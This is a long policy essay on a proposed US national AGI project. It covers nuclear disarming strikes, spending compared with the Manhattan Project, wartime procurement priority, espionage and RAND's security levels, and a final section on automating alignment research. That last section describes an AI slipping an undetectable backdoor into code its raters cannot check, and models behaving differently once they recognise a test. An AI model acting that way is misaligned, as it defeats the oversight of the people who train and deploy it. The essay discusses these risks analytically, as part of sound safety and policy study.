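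But the attack would have to be almost perfect. Suppose the rival has 100 hidden missiles, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 100 is only 37%. Even at 99.9% per missile, the attacker has about a one-in-ten chance of losing a city. An attacker who destroys each missile with 99% probability would face the same risk if it also had a missile defence that stopped nine out of ten surviving missiles. The ability to destroy hidden missiles is therefore much more dangerous when combined with good defence than either is alone, but only a very reckless president would accept a one-in-ten chance of losing a city without an extreme reason.

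The calculation assumes that the missiles fail independently. An attack on the network that carries launch orders could disable many of them at once, which makes hacking a more worrying threat than drones chasing submarines one by one. But a mistake that runs through the attacker's whole plan would help the defender. For example, if the attacker's model of the ocean were wrong, a whole class of submarines might escape.

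Fearon argues that countermeasures would work even against superintelligence. A state could protect the systems that control its nuclear weapons from hacking by cutting them off from outside networks. If an attacker used superintelligence to build a nearly perfect missile defence, he says, the state could deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Smugglers get huge quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and a government could have small nuclear devices smuggled in the same way and hidden in the attacker's cities before any war began.

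He also thinks an attacker could never be confident enough to strike. A disarming nuclear strike can happen only once, against an enemy who is trying to spoil it, and no one can rehearse the whole thing. The attacker therefore couldn't find and fix faults through daily use, as the operators of an air traffic system can. Simulations would help, but the attacker couldn't know whether they were accurate. Even a superintelligence couldn't get some of the missing information beforehand. For example, it couldn't predict which plan a general would choose by tossing a coin in a closed room.

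Disconnecting a network from the internet is a useful countermeasure, but not a foolproof one. The Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010 even though their control computers had no internet connection. Launch arrangements that don't depend on a network are safer. Each British missile submarine carries a safe containing a handwritten letter from the prime minister, which hackers can't alter, telling the captain what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, although he doubts that nuclear weapons would be anyone's main concern by then.

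Time is the biggest difficulty for Fearon's argument, because countermeasures also take planning, money and factories, and a very sudden leap might catch a rival before it had finished them. But the defender has an easier job. China and Russia already have weapons that can destroy American cities, and they need to keep only a few of them usable, while the attacker has to stop nearly all of them. Fearon's conclusion seems right for most plausible speeds of AI progress. It is least convincing if superintelligence arrives within months and is already expert at attacking command systems.

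Even successful countermeasures would have drawbacks. Fearon notes that states rushing to restore their deterrents would spend heavily and take new risks. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a weaker state losing ground might be tempted to automate its launch decisions, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. An American lead could therefore make nuclear war more likely even if the United States still couldn't win one.

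His argument also leaves the leader with a great deal. It mainly rules out a leader that can take large amounts of territory from a nuclear-armed state or force it to give way on its most vital interests. Most countries have no nuclear weapons to protect them, and even China might have to give way in smaller disputes over trade or influence. A proponent could say this advantage is worth having, and she might be right. But the United States already seeks this kind of large military edge over China in other ways, and losing it would be far less terrible than being conquered. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that countries that come second without being dominated may eventually catch up.

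A government approaching a decisive advantage would probably first see signs of it in tests against its own forces. No one can rehearse a full disarming strike, but the US Navy can test new sensors against its own submarines, and the Air Force can try to find truck-mounted launchers that the Army has hidden for the test. If AI could reliably find American submarines at sea, the case for a decisive advantage would become much stronger, though the Navy would have strong reasons to keep that result secret.

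## Would a national project get there sooner?

Several American companies are already trying to build AGI, so a national project helps in a race only if it would be faster than they are. The case for one used to be largely about money, but it is now weak because four companies are spending about six times the share of US GDP that the Manhattan Project took at its peak. The government could still speed up power supply and permits. It could also make the companies pool their chips, which might save about a year.

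### How the sums compare

The Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each took 0.4% of US GDP in their most expensive year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). Berg and Ho (2025) worked out what spending on that scale could buy in AI in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, written for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in computing. They put 0.4% of GDP at about $122 billion a year. They also considered $244 billion, or 0.8%, the share they give for all of NASA in the Apollo years.

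Berg and Ho estimated that a government that spent on this scale and put most of the country's AI chips into one project could train a model with 2 × 10²⁹ calculations by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-4, and about two years ahead of the trend. They assumed that the extra demand would not push up the price of chips. They warned that engineers need time for trial runs before a very large training run, however much money they have.

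Private spending has since exceeded both sums. After first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on data centers, chips and other capital projects in 2026. In *Follow the CAPEX*, the investor Charles Fitzgerald (2026) put the total at $720–740 billion after the third quarter, and thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027.

| Spending | Share of US GDP | Amount at 2025 GDP |
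|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | 0.4% | $122 billion |
| Apollo, peak year | 0.4% | $122 billion |
| Berg and Ho's larger project | 0.8% | $244 billion |
| Four companies, 2026 | 2.4% | $730 billion |

The table uses a GDP of $30.5 trillion, which Berg and Ho's figures imply. The economy has grown since, but even with a GDP of $33 trillion, the companies' share would be 2.2%.

The comparison somewhat overstates what the companies spend on developing AI. Their $730 billion covers the whole world and includes Amazon's warehouses, and many of the chips will serve paying customers rather than train new models. But if only a sixth of the money went into building more capable AI, it would still match the Manhattan Project's share.

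A federal program on the Manhattan Project's scale would therefore add about as much as the four companies already spend in two months. Some of that money would only raise prices. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in April that higher component prices accounted for about $25 billion of the company's planned $190 billion in spending (Stocktwits, *Microsoft, Meta And Google Just Silenced AI Spending Critics*, 2026). By October Microsoft expected to spend about $170 billion. Hood said that outside suppliers had delivered capacity late and that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, 2026). Microsoft was short of working data centers, and a federal project would have had to wait for them too.

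Public money would matter more if investors lost patience, and there are signs they might. In the first nine months of 2026, the four companies and Oracle spent $557 billion on capital projects, more than the $543 billion in cash their businesses generated. Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026), citing a Reuters analysis, reports that this was the first such shortfall since 2011. Of the fund managers surveyed by Bank of America in November, 52% expected at least one of the big AI spenders to announce a cut within six months, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026).

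A government can keep paying for much longer than private investors can. The Manhattan Project's managers first estimated a cost of about $148 million but spent $2.2 billion, and most members of Congress didn't know what they were paying for. If a financial crisis stopped private investment while AI was still improving quickly, a federal programme could make a large difference. But investors might also leave because AI proved less useful than they hoped, and then there would be less reason to race. A government promise to buy computing power if a financial crisis stopped private investment would cost little while the boom lasts.

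### What a DX rating does to an order book

The USCC also asked for priority. The government ranks its orders under the Defense Production Act of 1950. Most military orders carry a DO rating, which puts them ahead of commercial orders. A DX rating outranks both. A supplier generally has to accept a rated order, postpone other work if it can't otherwise meet the delivery date, and put the same rating on the parts it buys for the job, which extends the priority down the supply chain.

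Suppose a factory makes 40 large electrical transformers a year and has already sold the next three years' output. A data-center company that orders ten today would normally wait more than three years. With a DX rating, it would get them in about three months, but the factory would still make 40 a year, so every other customer would wait three months longer.

A priority rating helps a project most when it needs a small share of something many others are buying. The Manhattan Project had a top-priority rating when the whole war economy was competing for materials. A national AGI project would similarly compete with electric utilities for transformers and gas turbines. Advanced AI chips are different because the other customers are mostly AI companies. If the government gave OpenAI a top-priority (DX) rating for chips, Google and Anthropic might wait longer. If it gave all three a DX rating,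 none would outrank the others, and they would have to share the front of some queues with nuclear missile programmes.

American priority orders also don't bind factories abroad. The government can tell Nvidia whom to serve first, but Nvidia only designs its chips. TSMC makes most of the advanced ones in Taiwan, and much of the memory comes from South Korea.

### Power, permits and people

The state could help most with electricity. Berg and Ho calculated that their project would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Power plants of more than 3 gigawatts have historically taken about five years to build, but they thought the government could find the power by 2027 because developers already planned to open 8.8 gigawatts of new gas plants that year. Officials, unlike a company, could direct those plants' output to the project or requisition electricity from existing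 plants nearby. But households and factories would then have to get their power from somewhere else, and a president would need to give them a good explanation.

Officials can also shorten environmental reviews and offer federal land, although states and counties control many other permits. None of this requires a national AGI project. Congress could speed up permits for every data center, and the companies would build faster while still competing with each other.

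Government has less to offer in recruiting researchers. Federal salary scales stop at around $200,000, while Meta reportedly offered some AI researchers packages worth more than $100 million in 2025. A project that worked through contractors could avoid the salary scale. Secrecy would be a harder problem, because security clearances normally require citizenship and many of the best researchers in American laboratories are foreign. Faster visas would help, but they would help the companies just as much.

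### When a crash programme can work

A bigger budget doesn't help if nobody knows what to spend it on. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, imagine a US government that decides in 1932 to spend 40% of GDP on military uses of nuclear physics. They think it would probably still have had no bomb by 1935, because physicists had not yet broken the problem into parts that thousands of engineers could work on, such as enriching uranium and shaping explosives, as they had by 1942.

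Levin and Maas use "surface area" to mean how many people can usefully work on a problem at once. A crash programme can work once researchers have made the main discoveries and the remaining problems are clear enough for engineers to work on in parallel. Levin and Maas compare this stage to a runway that a state could sprint down, but they allow that AGI may have no such stage. A single unexpected discovery might suddenly make existing machines far more capable, in which case a huge budget would have made little difference beforehand.

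The United States has already tried one crash AI programme too early. From 1983 to 1993 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran the Strategic Computing Initiative in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government effort to build intelligent computers. DARPA wanted a machine that could see, hear, speak and think like a human within ten years. It paid for everything from chip manufacturing to AI software, and by 1985 it had 92 projects at 60 institutions. Contractors and universities were to build the parts, which DARPA would then combine, much as NASA had done for Apollo.

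By the late 1980s, DARPA was clearly going to miss its main goal. Insiders blamed poor organisation and the difficulty of making the parts work together. A new head of DARPA's computing office cut the AI research deeply after 1987. The programme did produce useful results, including early self-driving vehicles and a logistics planner that the military used in the 1991 Gulf War. By 1995 the planner had reportedly saved enough money to cover thirty years of DARPA's spending on AI. Japan's project, the rival DARPA had feared, also missed its goals.

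The initiative cost about $1 billion in all, which after inflation is less than two days of the four companies' spending in 2026. Levin and Maas argue that it failed because DARPA had a very primitive idea of what human-level AI would require and wrongly thought a concentrated effort could achieve it. This is more convincing than the explanation a proponent could give, that the initiative was too small. Levin and Maas add that even if nine such efforts start too early, a tenth may succeed.

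AI in 2026 passes their test much better than it did in 1983, or in 2020 when they wrote. They suggest six signs that a crash programme could work:

- *A list of sub-problems.* This is the weakest of the six today. Researchers can name weaknesses, such as learning from few examples, but they have no agreed list of what would complete an AGI.
- *A known relation between inputs and results.* Researchers can predict fairly well how a model's errors in predicting text will fall as they add computing power and data. They can't predict from this when a model will match the best humans at everything.
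- *Progress that depends on capital more than on rare insights.* The data-center boom suggests that it largely does.
- *Several approaches to try in parallel.* Rival companies are already trying different ones.
- *Fast feedback.* A programmer can test a piece of code in seconds, but a large training run takes months.
- *The behaviour of people with inside knowledge.* In 2020 no AI laboratory had even a few billion dollars a year. Levin and Maas wrote that a sudden rise in funding would suggest that a laboratory had found ways to use it.

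The last sign is dramatic but ambiguous, because companies also build data centers to serve customers. Fitzgerald counts how often executives mention superintelligence when they present their results, and found no mentions at Amazon or Google in the third quarter. The boom is good evidence that more money buys better AI products, but weaker evidence that anyone has a plan for AGI.

The goal is also less clear than in earlier crash programmes. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each had a single concrete goal and the government as customer. It contrasts them with the disappointing energy research of the 1970s, which had several conflicting goals and had to produce things that people would buy. The Manhattan Project's managers could test whether a bomb exploded, but the commissioners' definition of AGI has two different thresholds, so the managers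 of an AGI project would have no such clear test of success.

Passing the roadmap test also doesn't show that the state should run the programme. If more spending would now bring progress, companies can spend more too, and they are. Levin and Maas described a crash programme as having roughly ten to a hundred times the resources of existing projects, which they thought only a few rich states could afford. Amazon alone plans to spend about $220 billion this year. Ten times that would be about 7% of US GDP, eighteen times the Manhattan Project's share, and no one has proposed a budget of that size to Congress.

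### Would merging the companies speed things up?

Without such a budget, a government could still make the companies work together. According to Berg and Ho, pooling the companies' chips would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power, enough to put it about a year ahead. If the computing power behind the largest training runs grows fourfold each year, a gain of 4.5 times equals about thirteen months of growth. The companies would also stop repeating each other's experiments, and each could learn the others' algorithmic secrets.

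But the gain from pooling chips comes only once, while any damage to innovation would accumulate. Suppose that the supply of chips grows equally fast either way, but that algorithms become three times as efficient each year while the companies compete and only twice as efficient after a merger. The merged project would start with a 4.5-fold advantage over where the best company would have been. That advantage would shrink to 3-fold after one year and 2-fold after two, and would disappear during the fourth. A merger therefore makes more sense for someone who expects AGI in two years than for someone who expects it in ten. It also has to happen fast, since a year of negotiations and moving offices would use up most of the thirteen months.

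Competition has mattered in AI before. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, but OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT and pushed Google to hurry. A single project under Google's managers might have waited longer to release a chatbot. The Manhattan Project's managers deliberately duplicated some work, making both enriched uranium at Oak Ridge and plutonium at Hanford, because they weren't sure which bomb fuel they could produce. A merged AGI project could also keep rival teams, but each would get only part of the pooled chips.

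Taking chips away from customers would be expensive too. If the project used most of the chips for training, the companies would lose much of the revenue that pays for new data centers, and the Treasury would have to replace it. The government's 0.4% of GDP would be very small by comparison.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, takes no firm view on whether a merger would speed up American development. It weighs the benefit of pooling chips against more bureaucracy and less innovation. It also says China might respond by merging its own companies or by blockading Taiwan to slow the United States down. An American project could then finish earlier than the separate companies would have, but with a smaller lead over China.

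The speed of a national project would depend heavily on whether researchers stayed. Within days of OpenAI's board dismissing Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. If the American labs were merged, researchers would have no American rival to join, but many are rich enough to stop working. Scientists at Los Alamos accepted isolation and military security because they believed they were racing Hitler to build the bomb. Joseph Rotblat, the only one known to have left for reasons of conscience, quit in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up on its bomb. Researchers in a merged AGI project would also want to know whether their rival was racing, and the public evidence about China would give many of them a reason to leave.

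## Would centralizing the work stop espionage?

Pooling the companies' chips might put an American project a year ahead, but China could erase that lead by stealing the results. A closed government site would probably make model weights much harder to steal. It would do less to protect the ideas in researchers' heads, and it couldn't stop a rival from imitating a system that the project sold to the public. The government could give much of this protection to several companies without merging them.

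### What a rival could take

Model weights are the most immediately useful thing to steal, because a thief with enough chips can run the system the same day. They are also the easiest to guard. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which draws on interviews with 32 experts, gives two reasons. The files are enormous, and hardly anyone needs to read them whole, so engineers can work through an interface that lets them use the model but not copy it. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and the data center limits outgoing traffic to one megabyte a second. Copying them out would take 23 days, during which security staff might notice, while a ten-page description of how to train the model would get out in under a second.

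That description is an algorithmic secret. RAND's sequel, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), explains that such secrets are spread across laptops, chat messages, slides and people's memories. It lists 44 ways to steal them, including reading a screen over someone's shoulder, recruiting a former employee and getting a researcher to talk at a conference. Important ideas are often no harder to steal than trivial ones, and the transformer was simple enough that an overheard phone call could have leaked it.

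*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) cites researchers at the frontier laboratories who said that a single insight could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a tenfold gain equals about two years of progress. Someone who stole the insight would still need chips, data and good engineers to use it, but it could improve every model they built afterwards, whereas stolen weights go out of date.

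A rival can also copy a system's behaviour without breaking in. It sends the system a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which could look like normal use by a busy customer. Anthropic competes with these companies, and outsiders can't check its figures.

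A secure site stops distillation only if the project keeps its system away from outside users, which would be expensive. Harris and Harris suggest repaying the project's private investors by selling the models that it can sell safely, but rivals could imitate any model on sale. If the project sold only its older models, rivals would be copying older behaviour.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines security levels by the attackers a system should be able to stop. The budgets in the table are upper limits for a single operation.

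| Level | Attack to stop | Attackers' people and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals | One skilled person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year | $10 million |
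| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion |

The most capable states can mount more than a hundred SL4-type operations a year, but only a handful of top-priority ones. If Chinese leaders believed that AGI would decide the balance of power, stealing it would surely be a top priority. An American project would therefore need SL5. Even SL5 would not guarantee protection, because RAND defines it as security that someone could "plausibly" claim would stop most top-priority operations.

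To protect weights at SL5, a project would need a completely isolated network, frequent inspections of its devices, and formal verification of key hardware. It would also have to block side channels, such as the faint radio signals that computers give off. Protecting ideas at the same level would change researchers' lives much more. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list security clearances, travel restrictions, living quarters on site and a ban on remote work. Nobody could work in more than one of the most sensitive parts of the project.

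Judging by their public statements, the laboratories are well below this. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced stronger protection for the model's weights, but said this did not cover sophisticated insiders or state programmes aimed specifically at the company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote in 2026 only that most frontier developers "might" already be taking the measures at the lower levels. No frontier laboratory seems to have publicly claimed to meet SL4 or SL5 by late 2026.

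A security expert told Harris and Harris that even reaching SL4 would take 18 months to two years and require a massive investment. A laboratory that started when they published in April 2025 would finish between October 2026 and April 2027. SL5 would take longer. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is the first revision of a standard for data centers at that level, so companies have only recently had detailed requirements to build to.

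State ownership would bring staff with security clearances and access to classified warnings, but governments lose secrets too. RAND's examples of badly breached organisations include several American intelligence agencies and the Iranian nuclear programme. The National Security Agency (NSA) and the CIA have both lost hacking tools, which is a reason to doubt that either could guard a superintelligence.

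### Gladstone's case that China is already inside

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the consultancy Gladstone AI, make the most alarming claim about current security: "All of our frontier labs are almost certainly CCP-penetrated." They spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including laboratory researchers and executives, intelligence officers, former state hackers, data-center builders and constitutional lawyers. In November 2024 they toured a data center with former special forces operators, who looked for ways to attack it.

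The claim that spies have penetrated the AI laboratories rests mainly on the judgment of unnamed people. A former defense official with long experience in counterintelligence thought all the laboratories were severely penetrated. A former intelligence official described cases in which unpublished Google research had reached Chinese universities. A former OpenAI researcher said he had known of two security flaws that together would have let someone steal the company's most valuable model weights unnoticed, and that managers knew about the flaws but left them unfixed for months.

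Outsiders can check very little of this because the sources are anonymous and many passages are blacked out. The brothers also randomized the length of the blacked-out text so that nobody could guess the words. This secrecy is reasonable, since they were describing real weaknesses, but a reader can't tell whether several sources knew of separate thefts or were repeating the same rumour. Former spies know how easy espionage is, but they may also tend to overestimate how common it is.

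The brothers go further than their evidence when they advise assuming that China knows every algorithmic secret the American laboratories have. They argue that the secrets are easy to steal, but that doesn't show that anyone has stolen all of them, and they admit having no specific information about which Chinese companies received them. They note that DeepSeek's R1 model matched OpenAI's o1 on many tests in January 2025, within months of o1's release. Theft could explain that, but so could good engineers who had learned from OpenAI's announcement that such a model was possible. The brothers also credit DeepSeek with three techniques that made training more than ten times as efficient.

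The public cases are more modest. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. While working with Chinese companies, he had pasted Google's files into a notes application on his work laptop, converted them to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that runs its data centers, not model weights. Stolen secrets could also go to a domestic rival. In an August 2025 lawsuit, xAI accused a former engineer of taking its secrets to a new job at OpenAI.

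RAND knew of at least one leak, and arguably two, of a leading model's weights. In the clearer case, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online in 2023, after Meta gave researchers access to them. Nobody seems to have documented a foreign state stealing a frontier model's weights. That is weak evidence that no state has done so, because national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public.

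"Penetrated" could mean one informant in an office or steady theft of model weights. An informant is very likely at companies of this size. Steady theft would mean that the United States has no lead in models to protect, and a claim that it is happening needs better evidence than Harris and Harris have published. The intelligence committees in Congress could ask for that evidence.

### The Gladstone plan

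Harris and Harris want the government to delay China's work and to secure American laboratories before speeding up their research. Without good security, they argue, faster American progress would help China at least as much as the United States. Private companies would do the daily work, probably under the Department of Energy's supervision. The government would pay for security, oversight and research on controlling AI, while investors would keep paying to make it more capable.

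They would build new data centers on empty land far from cities, where strangers are easier to spot. They want faster and deeper vetting than the ordinary clearance process provides, and parts from suppliers that China doesn't control. One worrying part is a small chip that monitors each server's temperature and power, and keeps running when the server is off. Whoever controls the chip has privileged access to the server, and one Taiwanese company makes about 70% of the world's supply.

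The plan also includes attacks on Chinese projects and spy networks, because the operators interviewed for it doubted that defence alone could work. Sabotage could also make theft easier. One operator thought he could disable a $2 billion data center for at least six months with equipment costing under $30,000. If China did that to the project's secure site, the managers would have to stop work or move it somewhere easier to steal from.

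Harris and Harris sensibly want a secure site before the most important research begins, but this conflicts with the case for speed. Several teams told them that existing data centers probably can't be upgraded to the security they want. A new one can take well over a year to build, and replacing Chinese suppliers would take several years. Waiting for a secure site would use up most or all of the year gained by pooling chips, and starting sooner would mean doing that research in buildings that Harris and Harris consider unsafe.

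### Who spied on the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project had advantages in keeping secrets that a modern imitation would lack. The United States was at war, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, told most workers only what they needed to know. Thousands of people at Oak Ridge operated machines without knowing that they were separating uranium for a bomb. Censors read the mail at Los Alamos, army agents followed scientists under suspicion, and famous physicists travelled under false names.

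Soviet agents still got the design. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, gave a courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, weeks before its first test. American officials had relied on British assurances that he was safe. Theodore Hall, a Los Alamos physicist, had offered to help the Soviet Union in 1944, when he was nineteen. David Greenglass, an army machinist, supplied rough sketches of the moulds for the bomb's explosive lenses. George Koval, trained by Soviet military intelligence, worked at Oak Ridge and at a plant in Ohio that produced material for the bomb's trigger.

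The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the Nagasaki bomb in August 1949. The historian David Holloway estimated that it could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without its spies, and other estimates of the time saved are typically one to two years. The spies couldn't supply uranium ore, reactors or a plutonium factory, which took Soviet workers years to find or build.

Stolen model weights would save a rival much more time than the bomb design Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union, because weights are the finished product. Algorithmic secrets are more like that design. A rival that stole them would know what to build, but a shortage of chips could hold China back much as a shortage of uranium held back the Soviet Union. The secrets may lose their value sooner than the design did, since a training method can be obsolete in a year, while the Nagasaki design still worked in 1949.

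The spies' motives may also be a poor guide to the threat today. Fuchs and Hall acted out of conviction, at a time when the Soviet Union was an American ally. Harris and Harris worry more about Chinese officials threatening a researcher's relatives. Vetting for political sympathies would miss a researcher who is loyal to the United States but could be coerced through threats to a mother in Shanghai.

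### Two thousand insiders

Suppose 2,000 people in a national project know valuable secrets, and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking them in any year. If the leaks are independent, the chance that nobody leaks in a given year is 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 14%. The chance of at least one leak is therefore about 86% in one year and more than 99% over three years.

The 0.1% figure is invented. For the project's yearly chance of a leak to fall to 10%, each person's chance of leaking would have to be about one in 19,000. No background check can distinguish such a person from someone with a one-in-1,000 chance.

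Compartments help by limiting how much each leaker can reveal. If the same people are divided into 20 groups of 100, each knowing a twentieth of the secrets, the chance of a leak somewhere is still 86%. But each group has only about a 10% chance of leaking, so on average the project loses about a tenth of its secrets in a year. Without compartments, a single leaker could reveal all of them.

Some people have to see the whole plan. If 20 of the 2,000 do, the chance that at least one of them leaks is about 2% a year. Compartments would then reduce the yearly chance of losing everything in one leak from 86% to 2%, while barely affecting the chance of losing something.

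Real spies would do better than this because they would target the people who know most. Secrets also don't divide into twenty equally valuable parts. If one group discovers something as important as the transformer, the 10% chance of that discovery leaking matters more than the chance of leaks from all the other groups combined.

Los Alamos showed both effects. Greenglass knew little beyond his workshop, and his sketches were crude. Fuchs knew almost everything about the design, partly because J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, had insisted that its scientists discuss their problems freely. Oppenheimer thought, probably correctly, that this would help them finish the bomb sooner.

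Automation could reduce the number of human insiders, but it might also remove the barriers between compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to all of a company's code might reveal one group's work to another. If copies of an AGI did most of the research, each compartment would need its own copies, and managers would have to stop them from sharing what they learned with copies in other compartments.

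### One guarded site or several

Forethought gives reasons why merging the companies could make espionage harder or easier. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, fewer models to guard, more money for security than any one company, and closer help from the government. But it would be a more valuable target, so China might attack it earlier and try harder. Some weaknesses also grow with the number of people and buildings, so a very large project could be easier to infiltrate than several small ones.

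Centralizing would affect the risk of theft differently for weights and ideas. Suppose three companies have equally good models, and each has a 20% chance of losing its weights in a given year. A thief needs only one of the models, and the chance that at least one is stolen is 49%. A merged project with the same 20% chance would be much safer, but it would lose most of that benefit if China's extra effort raised the chance to 45%.

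Separate companies already compartmentalize ideas. An informant at OpenAI can't reveal Google's methods unless those methods have already leaked to OpenAI. A merger would let researchers learn from one another, which is much of its appeal, but a spy among them would learn more too. Managers could limit what the old companies' teams share, but the project would then lose some of the speed that justified the merger.

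Forethought suggests that the government could secure several projects instead. It could supply the protection itself, or set very high standards and have the companies pay to meet them. The largest companies already spend so much on data centers that money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Staff with security clearances and NSA specialists are scarcer, and spreading them over several companies would leave fewer for each. Forethought admits that its researchers aren't security experts and could be wrong about this.

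They also argue that a merger is more likely to keep weights away from criminals and weaker states than from China, which has the skill to get through strong defences and would have more reason to try. The security argument for a merger is therefore better for proponents who mainly fear terrorists with a stolen model than for those who mainly fear China.

### What secrecy costs

The strictest rules would exclude or put off many of the people the project needs. A senior researcher at one leading laboratory told Harris and Harris that well over half of its researchers were born abroad, and that a large share were Chinese nationals. The brothers would expand a programme that lets the national laboratories hire foreigners for sensitive work. They also think that many of the best researchers see superintelligence as a calling and would put up with surveillance in a remote place to work on it.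 That may be true of the most committed, but it is a guess, and these researchers could easily retire instead.

Citizenship would be a poor test of loyalty. Hall, Greenglass and Koval were born in the United States, so a rule against foreigners at Los Alamos and Oak Ridge would have excluded only one of the four spies, Fuchs. It would also have excluded Enrico Fermi for most of the project, since he didn't become an American citizen until July 1944.

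Security also slows the researchers who stay. At the fourth level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would ban AI coding assistants that run on outside computers, so the project would have to run its own. Researchers would have to wait for permission to move data or to ask colleagues about their work. Secrecy would also make outside safety review harder.

Security measures that slow research can set a project back as much as theft. Suppose that security makes research 20% slower. In two years the project would make about 19 months of progress, a loss of five months. The security would be worthwhile if theft would otherwise have reduced the project's lead by a year, but not if theft would have reduced it by only three months. Harris and Harris accept that falling behind because of security would be as bad as falling behind because of theft, and they want the government to help pay for tools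 that make secure work less tedious.

The experts RAND consulted for the 2026 study agreed that basic protection was necessary and that insiders were a danger. They disagreed about whether the most disruptive measures were worthwhile. Several who had worked in ordinary cybersecurity doubted the value of soundproof rooms and shielded buildings, while most of those from the intelligence agencies thought them essential against a state. The disagreement is hard to settle in public because the best evidence about what Chinese spies can do is classified.

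The project's managers might not learn that their security had failed until years later. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, four and a half years after he gave away the design, and the Russian government honoured Koval publicly only in 2007. The managers could find out sooner by giving each compartment a slightly different false detail, such as a wrong setting in a training recipe, and watching for it in Chinese papers or models. If the detail turned up, they would know which group had leaked, but its absence would tell them little, since a careful thief would test the recipe and correct the mistake.

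## Can alignment be solved during an intelligence explosion?

A project that finishes first and keeps its secrets still needs a system that does what its owners intend. Nobody knows how to ensure this for a superintelligence. Proponents expect to solve the problem during development, mostly by having AI do the research. In 2026, automated researchers reduced some well-understood faults in AI models. There is much less evidence that they could tell whether a superintelligence is safe, and an intelligence explosion would leave people very little time to check the AI's research.

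### The plan

AI companies align their models largely by having people rate the models' answers, then training the models to give more answers like the ones rated highly. This works only if the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) imagines an AI that writes a million lines of code in a programming language it has just invented. A rater couldn't tell whether the code contained a secret way in for attackers, so training couldn't discourage the AI from putting one there.

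Aschenbrenner worked on this problem at OpenAI. His plan avoids having people supervise a superintelligence directly:

1. Researchers align the first systems able to automate AI research. These systems will already beat people at some tasks, such as coding, but he expects their design to resemble that of today's models.
2. Once the researchers trust these systems, they set millions of copies to work on alignment, alongside the copies that are making AI more capable.
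3. People check the results, with help from AI, and decide whether the next generation is safe enough to build.
4. The new generation takes over the research, and the cycle repeats until it reaches superintelligence.

He compares a person supervising a true superintelligence to a first grader supervising someone with a doctorate. He thinks a person supervising the first automated researchers would be more like a smart high-school student.

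That student would still need help, and Aschenbrenner suggests several kinds. Judging work is usually easier than doing it. He needs months to write a paper, for example, but only a couple of hours to tell whether someone else's is any good. An AI assistant could point a reviewer to a suspicious line among the million. Researchers might also train a model to be honest on questions they can check and find that it stays honest on questions they can't. He and his colleagues tested a version of this idea by having a small model supervise a larger one, which closed part of the gap between the two models' abilities.

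In case alignment fails anyway, he also wants the project to keep its systems off outside networks, remove biology and chemistry from their training data, and perhaps use as much computing power to monitor them as to run them. He thinks the plan has a reasonable chance of working for systems somewhat more capable than people, but admits that muddling through like this "is in some sense a terrible plan", given the stakes.

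OpenAI once had a similar plan. In 2023 it set up a Superalignment team to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, and promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The company disbanded the team in 2024, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a press report that it never kept the promise. This doesn't show that the plan was technically wrong. But Aschenbrenner wants developers to be ready to give alignment a large share of their computing power during an intelligence explosion, and that promise would be much harder to keep because they would also want every chip for the race.

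### Why proponents don't want to solve alignment first

The best argument for building powerful systems before solving alignment is that alignment researchers need those systems, even though waiting would seem safer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain that results from weak models are often a poor guide to strong ones. For example, the behaviour of a model that can't recognise a test is weak evidence of how a model that can recognise one would behave. Stronger systems could also do the research themselves. In its safety plan, Google DeepMind likewise expects future AI to improve human oversight, and perhaps to replace some of it.

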